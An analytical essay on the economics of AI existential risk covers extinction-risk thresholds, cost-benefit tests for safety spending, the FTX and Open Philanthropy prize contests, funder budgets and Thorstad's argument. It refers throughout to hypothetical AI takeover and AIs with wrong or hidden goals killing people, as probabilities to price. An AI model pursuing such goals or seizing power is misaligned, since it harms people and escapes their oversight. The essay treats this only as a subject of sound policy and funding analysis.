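Jones takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner acting for a representative person would want it built at all. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no existential risk. With one, growth is much faster, but the AI may have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. They calculate the probability of extinction at which the two futures are equally good. These are their results when people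 discount the future by 3% a year:

| | Growth of 5% a year with AI | Growth of 30% a year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk aversion (θ = 1) | 8.7% | 45% |
| Higher risk aversion (θ = 2) | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

The parameter θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When θ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, so people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming extremely rich and lose a great deal by dying. Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 2 realistic and conclude that society should refuse the gamble unless the risk is below about 1 in 100,000.

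This conclusion depends on placing an extremely high value on life. The published figures can be reproduced by assuming that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be barely worth living. When θ is 2, that makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption. A year of life is usually valued at about $250,000, or six years of consumption, according to slides by Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who discussed Jones's paper in 2025. With six in place of 47,000, the same calculation gives a tolerable risk of about 8% if AI raises growth to 30%, and about 6% if it raises growth to 10%. A 7% risk is therefore close to the tolerable level rather than thousands of times too high.

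Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied a similar gamble, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year. In slides from August 2025, he reports that a society with θ = 1 would accept a 33% risk of extinction, while a more cautious one would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, even a very cautious society would accept about 25%. People already face death from diseases such as cancer and heart disease, so they would accept a larger new risk in exchange for cures.

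The answer depends heavily on how cautious people are, and the evidence on this conflicts. Lashkari points out that the value people put on their lives rises only slowly with income, which implies a θ between about 0.3 and 0.8. People with a θ in that range would accept even larger gambles than those in the first row of the table. Growiec and Prettner cite other studies that put θ at 1 or above, and an evolutionary argument that people should fear a shared disaster more than the same risk faced by each person separately. They also note that the decision may fall to a few leaders of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are less cautious than most people.

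Growiec and Prettner find that if society builds the AI anyway, people with θ = 1 would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. By the same formula, they would give up about 77% to avoid a 7% chance. These shares are less extreme than they sound because consumption grows by 30% a year in this scenario, so people who gave up seven-eighths of it would be back at their starting level in about seven years. The figures measure how much safety would be worth if the payment removed all the risk, but a government would still have to find out whether anyone can supply that safety.

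### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many arguments for spending on existential risk rely on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't use this reasoning, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept them. They argue that governments don't need it, since the tests already applied to road safety and pollution would justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

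Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, to get a total risk of about 17%. Using 7% for AI would lower the total only to about 14%. If the 17% risk is spread evenly over the century, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

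They propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With nine billion people in the world, at least five-ninths of Americans would die in such a disaster, so the package saves

0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500

The American lives saved on average are worth $1.27 trillion, even at the Transportation Department's lowest value of $7 million a life. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits after ten years, and apply the government's highest discount rate of 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With what they consider more reasonable inputs, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

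Simple multiplication works here because the amounts are small. The package costs about $1,200 per American over a decade, so nobody has to give up food or rent to pay for it, and it lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800.

The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining thousands of possible worlds that fit the evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That judgement is plausible, but it covers the whole package, and more than 90% of the money they itemise is for defence against pandemics. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. That spending would pass the same test on its own if it lowered the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, which means preventing a catastrophe in about one in 65,000 possible worlds.

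### What a billion dollars buys

Jones offers no evidence that spending reduces the risk, and his July 2025 slides list what evidence exists as an open question. His rough calculations also show how poorly constrained the inputs are. In March he multiplied an effectiveness of 0.01 by a risk of 1%, and in July he multiplied an effectiveness of 0.1 by a risk of 0.1%. Both calculations give a recommended share of about 1.8% of GDP.

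Economists and funders use models with very different assumptions about what spending can achieve. The table converts three of them to the same scale, including the one Denkenberger and colleagues used to compare AI safety with resilient foods. The last column values American lives at $10 million each and ignores discounting.

| | Reduction in risk from $1 billion, in percentage points | Benefit to Americans per dollar |
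|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 0.000008 | $0.28 |
| Shulman and Thornley, lowest estimate for all three dangers | 0.00025 | about $5 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | 0.175 | about $5,800 |

The highest assumption is about 20,000 times the lowest, while the worried participants and the sceptics in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues differed by a factor of less than 200 on the risk itself. Diminishing returns explain part of the 20,000-fold gap, because Jones averages over a whole year of US GDP, about $30 trillion, while Denkenberger and colleagues consider small additions to a small field. But returns decline only modestly in Jones's formula, and even the first $1 billion achieves little.

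A government can avoid choosing among these assumptions by asking how effective a given budget would have to be. In August 2025 Jones called spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify." That is about $300 per American, so at $10 million a life it would have to lower the risk by 0.003 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is about one part in 2,300 of a 7% risk, or one part in 125 of a 0.38% risk, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100. The test is easier to pass when the risk is higher, but passing it seems possible even at 0.38%.

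### Slower AI, other catastrophes and unknown probabilities

Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody showed this response was the right size. Lashkari adds that people knew how Covid killed and what lockdowns cost, whereas the danger from AI and the ways to spend money on reducing it are much less definite. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

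Lashkari also doubts that society can spend money on safety without affecting the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk, such as requiring companies to test systems before release, would slow AI development. The main drawback might then be a delay in cures and economic growth, which Jones's budget doesn't include. Such a policy could require little government money and still leave society worse off, or require a lot and leave society better off if the technology turned out to be dangerous.

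The value of a statistical life covers only death, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. If half of a 7% existential risk consists of such futures, the calculations above apply only to the remaining 3.5%. Those calculations may also undervalue extinction, because people who pay to protect their own lives usually expect their children and their country to outlive them.

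Another objection is that the probabilities are too uncertain to multiply. Economists call uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, when nobody can attach a reliable probability to an outcome. Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike this kind of uncertainty in itself. Such people could find each policy's worst case across every probability that seems possible, then choose the policy whose worst case is least bad.

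This rule favours spending on safety if only the size of the danger is in doubt. If the risk could be anywhere between 0.1% and 50%, the planner prepares for 50%. But the effect of the spending is also in doubt. In Jones's simulations, the worst case for any budget is a high risk that money can't reduce, so every dollar would be wasted and the planner spends nothing. Most people would find that too pessimistic. A less extreme version of the rule would give the worst case extra weight without ignoring the other cases.

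Lashkari's last and more practical suggestion is that society doesn't have to settle on one budget for the whole decade, because it will learn about the danger as it develops AI. It could start with a modest programme, find out which kinds of safety work reduce the risk, and expand those, but this works only if useful evidence arrives before the danger does.

### Saving lives for $5,000

Global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so $10 million per life seems a strange standard for any safety programme. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved. Counting everyone in the world, it costs about $80,000 per life if it reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, and $16,000 at their preferred estimate of 0.5 points. A donor who values all lives equally would do more good by giving to the charities.

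Governments usually compare the cost of a safety measure with what the people it protects would pay for it, not with the cost of saving lives elsewhere. A transport department, for example, judges a safety barrier by what the road's users would pay, not by the price of mosquito nets abroad. By that standard, $2.2 million is a low price for saving an American life. Health charities also probably couldn't spend $400 billion at $5,000 a life, because the cheapest opportunities would run out first.

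The choice of standard matters most for the AI part of the package. If AI has a 7% chance of killing at least five billion people over the next century, spread evenly, the risk in the next decade is about 0.7%. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would then have to remove about 0.2% of that decade's risk to pass the government's test, and between 5% and 6% of that risk to match the health charities.

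## How funders have used these probabilities

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for published analysis that changed its estimate of AI risk. The fund put a 15% probability on humanity going extinct or drastically curtailing its potential because it lost control of AGI, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75% (Beckstead, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*).

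### What the thresholds imply about the grants

The fund made similar offers for the date of AGI.

| Question | The fund's estimate | $500,000 for reaching | $1.5 million for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | 3% or 75% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Beckstead and colleagues set the thresholds far apart because large changes would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for their work. Presumably they wouldn't have spent very differently at 12% than at 15%. A grant that removes a fixed share of the risk would do a little less than half as much good at 7% as at 15%, and a little more than twice as much at 35%. It would do a fifth as much at 3% and five times as much at 75%. In effect, the fund offered $500,000 for an argument that roughly halved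 or doubled the estimated value of its AI grants, and $1.5 million for one that changed it fivefold.

The prizes were small compared with the grants they might improve. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that better answers could redirect "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". A $500,000 prize for a correction affecting $200 million in grants would pay for itself if the correction made that money do 0.25% more good.

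The contest's terms did not commit the fund to stop funding AI safety at a probability of 7%, or even 3%. One commenter on Beckstead's post, who worked in AI safety, argued that the field needed more solutions whatever the probability, and that the contest wouldn't produce any. Another pointed out that the contest offered no large prize for showing that the fund was right about the danger but was funding the wrong work. Beckstead replied that the team had wanted to start with something it could judge cleanly.

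### Two different figures of 7%

The prize threshold has little in common with the 7% upper bound from the early comparison of AI safety with resilient foods. The fund's figure assumed that AGI would arrive and covered only loss of control. It was also a best estimate, which Beckstead and colleagues defined as the odds at which they would be roughly willing to bet either way. The 7% in the food model was a 95th percentile and didn't assume AGI by a particular date.

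Converting the fund's estimate into an unconditional one shows how much this matters. Beckstead described his probability of AGI arriving in a given year as falling steadily, until it was about half as high in 2100 as in 2022. Combined with a 60% chance of AGI by 2100, this gives about 20% by 2043, which matches the table, and about 42% by 2070. The unconditional risk is then roughly

0.15 × 0.42 ≈ 6%.

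A funder considered very worried about AI put the unconditional probability of this catastrophe at 6%, below the 7% bound. At the prize threshold, the probability would have been about 3%. The 6% excludes the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070 and the risk that people use AI to seize power, which was the fund's other main concern, so its total for AI was probably higher. A best estimate of 6% is also compatible with a 95th percentile far above 7%.

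Beckstead was sympathetic to Carlsmith's analysis but thought its final figure might be somewhat low. Carlsmith originally estimated the risk at about 8% once the relevant systems become feasible, about one percentage point above the prize threshold. An entrant aiming for the lower prize therefore had to persuade the fund to accept a figure close to one that Beckstead already thought might be too low.

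The fund also planned to hire a panel of superforecasters, who could award $200,000 to an entry that the fund had wrongly passed over. Superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave a median of 1% for extinction from any cause by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Their question was narrower than the fund's, but a similar panel could easily have started below 3%, which would have left an optimistic entrant little room to lower the panel's estimate.

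FTX's bankruptcy in November, before the contest's December deadline, ended the Future Fund's spending on AI, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote in an added note that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and urged entrants to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy would hold in 2023. Nobody found out whether an argument could have changed the 15% estimate, or whether the fund would have changed its grants in response.

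### Paying for a challenge

Open Philanthropy (2023) called its contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's, but offered much less money ($225,000 across six essays) and set no thresholds. Its judges looked for new considerations that might affect their views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Bates's essay, which put the risk at 1.6%, won one of the two $25,000 third prizes.

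Most of the winners argued for less alarm. One claimed that investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, another that AI systems trained to imitate people are probably safe, and a third that systems are less than 1% likely to develop hidden bad goals by default. The judges warned that they didn't endorse every conclusion and had liked some entries for clearly stating an argument they disagreed with.

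Open Philanthropy made its largest award outside the contest, giving the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the persuasion tournament. Schukraft calls the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", presumably because the superforecasters' estimates stayed low after months of debate. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

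The challenge didn't lead to smaller grants. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, increased its spending on technical AI safety, security and building up the field from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It was on track to spend more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The superforecasters themselves favoured extra spending on AI, so accepting their probability wouldn't necessarily have meant a smaller budget. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily support a sceptic's view that the award was only a gesture.

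### Who pays for AI safety

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) collects figures for the main philanthropic funders, but many of the figures are guesses based on public information. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures and takes the rest from the bulletin.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | its own announcement |
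| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | growth to June, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | guess from grants announced so far |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | a planned range of $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | guess |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | new in 2026 |

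These add up to about $490 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The totals leave out spending by governments and AI companies, and may count some money twice because funders also give through one another. For 2025, the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving at $400 million instead of $351 million, apparently because it counts a different set of grants.

Not all of this money is for reducing existential risk. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes an AI resilience programme that covers model safety, tools for young users, and both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience together. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million in total.

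Coefficient Giving explains its growth mainly by timing. Its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they expect a wave of new donations that organisations need time to prepare for. Neither reason involves a higher probability of catastrophe given advanced AI. An earlier arrival raises the risk over the next few years, but it also makes spending soon more valuable even if the total risk stays the same.

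Much of the expected money would come from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 share price. That article was published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of funding to two stock market listings. The budget for AI safety may therefore depend more on how investors value AI companies than on any estimate of the risk from AI.

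Coefficient Giving doesn't put everything into AI either. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and as of late 2025 the largest share of their giving had gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations at $1 billion for 2026, about as much as it expected to spend on AI safety. A funder who fully trusted the model of Denkenberger and colleagues would find this split hard to justify, since AI safety ranks above global health in that model once the risk is above about 0.4%. Coefficient's budget looks more like that of a funder who doubts that a single calculation can determine how to divide its money.

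### What 59 safety leaders would fund

People who think the risk is high don't always want more money spent on it. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees beforehand, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, and at least three quarters were well above 7%.

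The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin". The scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The average was +0.78 for people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, but −0.14 for takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals.

The negative score is a total of only about −8 across 59 people, so it would have disappeared if eight of them had answered one step higher. Almost all of it comes from respondents who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources. A safer reading is that the group as a whole was content with the share of resources then going to misaligned AI.

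That is compatible with a median risk of 25%, although the combination is still surprising. The probability question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war, pandemics and human tyrants. One respondent said most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. More importantly, the 25% measures the size of the danger, while the resource question concerned a change from current spending. A person can consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and also think it already gets the right share of resources. One respondent thought all the problems deserved much more support and rated them by how neglected they were.

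The question was also ambiguous about whether the total budget was fixed. Respondents who imagined a growing budget could vote to increase funding for every area, but those who imagined a fixed one had to cut one area to increase another, and misaligned AI was probably the easiest to cut.

When respondents chose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy and policy ranked highest. Respondents evidently thought extra money would do more good by changing what companies and governments do than by funding more research. They were far from a random sample, and critics complained that the guest list favoured one circle within the field. But they are the right people to ask how a high risk estimate can go with a modest budget, because they are worried about the risk.

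### When more risk buys less safety

Funders often judge a cause by its tractability and neglectedness as well as its size. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already gets. With the logarithmic returns that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed, the benefit of the next dollar is proportional to

p × k / S,

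where p is the risk, k measures tractability and S is current spending. Doubling the risk doubles the benefit, but doubling the spending halves it again.

In the funding table, spending rises about 3.6-fold between 2025 and 2026. Someone who thought the next dollar was barely worth spending in 2025 at a risk of 7% would therefore need to believe the risk was about 25% to think the same in 2026. The required risk rises less if S should be all the money ever spent. Adding $1.8 billion to the $3 billion in Denkenberger and colleagues' model raises it only from 7% to about 11%.

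It may also be easier to change people's minds about tractability than about the size of the risk. A commenter on Beckstead's post said it would be very hard to find an argument that moved the risk from 15% to 1.5%, but that it seemed much easier to find one that changed the expected cost of solving the problem tenfold, which would have the same effect on the value of a grant.

The risk and the tractability may be linked, too. Suppose a programme lowers the odds of catastrophe by a small fixed fraction d. The probability then falls by about

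d × p × (1 − p).

The programme's benefit grows almost in proportion to the risk while the risk is low, peaks at 50% and then declines. Raising the risk from 7% to 25% makes the programme 2.9 times as valuable, but raising it from 50% to 90% cuts its value by almost two thirds. People who are nearly certain of doom can therefore have less reason to fund ordinary safety work than people who put the risk at 50%. They may prefer to fund something more drastic, such as a campaign to halt AI development.

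Safety spending can also do harm. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) warns that people worried about AI may have alerted others to how powerful it could become, and notes that their community helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017. If a grant does more to speed up a dangerous technology than to make it safe, a higher risk makes the grant worse.

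Defenders of larger budgets can reply that money can improve tractability, which is fixed in the formula. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. It has approved $160 million for a new alignment research organisation and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. If such groups grow well, the next billion dollars could be easier to spend usefully than the current billion.

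### Money without people

A shortage of staff, rather than money, can also limit how much funders give. A Coefficient Giving grant-maker writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that each new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Participants at the February summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not funding, was holding the field back.

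A commenter on the post wasn't convinced and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. The grant-maker answered that some organisations want money from other sources, that staff can't review every grantee every few months, and that some projects would do good but fall below Coefficient's standard for additional funding. A higher estimate of the risk would raise the value of all AI safety projects, so it wouldn't help these ones beat the others, but it could justify a larger total budget.

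A shortage of people limits how quickly spending can grow, but funders can raise that limit by paying higher salaries, training newcomers, or spending less time on each decision. Coefficient Giving now usually requires the approval of only one person besides the main investigator, and it approved $10 million for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions presumably let through more bad grants, but that is easier to justify if the danger from AI is large and close.

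### What to pay for one hundredth of a point

Some funders have tried to set a price for reducing existential risk by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. According to Sempere, Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. He warns against confusing this value with what a funder should pay. A glass of water may be worth thousands of dollars to someone dying of thirst, but they shouldn't pay that much if there is a working tap nearby.

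His alternative starts from the budget. He estimates that funders have $3 billion to $15 billion for existential risks and that the total risk from all causes over roughly the next century is 7% to 30%, which makes 7% his lower bound. If the whole budget could remove the whole risk, it would be a bargain at an average of about $5.4 million per basis point of risk, so anything cheaper deserves enthusiastic funding.

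With this rule, a higher risk lowers the price a funder should pay to remove each basis point of risk. A budget of $9 billion allows about $13 million per basis point if the risk is 7%, or 700 basis points, but only $3 million if the risk is 30%. A higher risk can justify raising more money for the cause as a whole, but a funder with a fixed budget has to be choosier about projects.

Sempere estimates that technical AI safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced, with a median of about $27 million. Denkenberger and colleagues' model implies about $57 million. By either central figure, typical safety research costs well over $5.4 million, his most ambitious standard, but easily meets his upper limit of roughly $3 billion. The $5.4 million figure would rise if the Anthropic money arrived, since it depends on how much funders have to spend.

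### Thorstad's argument about lasting risk

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that a high risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Harris, who summarises his paper *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same extinction risk r every century and each century it survives is worth v. Surviving this century is then worth v / r on average, because a future with a 20% risk per century lasts about five centuries and one with a 2% risk lasts about 50. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains

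f × r × (v / r) = f × v.

If the risk is the same every century, halving this century's risk is worth the same whether it is 20% or 2%. Halving a 20% risk is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it would save is only a tenth as long on average. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century of human survival.

If later centuries are better, a high lasting risk makes safety work less valuable, because humanity will probably die out before the best centuries arrive. If the danger is temporary, a high risk makes safety work more valuable. The table shows the gain from halving this century's risk, measured in centuries as good as the present one. In the middle column, the value of each century grows in equal steps (v, 2v, 3v and so on). In the last column, the value stays constant, but the risk is only 0.1% per century after this one.

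| Risk this century | Same risk forever | Same risk forever, centuries improve | Risk soon falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
| 7% | 0.5 | 7 | 35 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

People who think existential risk matters more than anything else therefore usually have to believe in a "time of perils", a fairly short dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect one and finds none convincing: humanity may grow wiser, richer societies may spend more on safety, and people may settle other planets. Settling Mars, for example, would offer little protection from a hostile AI that could follow people there.

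Readers of Harris's summary objected that Thorstad had left out the main reason people believe in a time of perils, which is AI. Advanced AI might protect humanity from later dangers, including other AI systems, if it goes well, but humanity may not survive if it goes badly. Another reader replied that the idea of an AI able to end nearly all risk forever is unproven and needs a long argument of its own, and that Thorstad was entitled to leave it for another paper.

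A constant risk of 7% or 20% per century is a poor model of AI risk, but surviving the arrival of very capable systems wouldn't guarantee a risk as low as 0.1% per century afterwards, because new systems and people willing to misuse them would keep appearing. Even a lasting risk of 1% per century would cut every figure in the last column to a tenth.

The argument also matters only to funders who count the distant future. A funder who wants to save people alive today does more good by halving a 20% risk than a 2% risk, whatever happens in later centuries. A funder choosing between AI safety and resilient foods can mostly ignore the argument, because the value of the future cancels out in that comparison.
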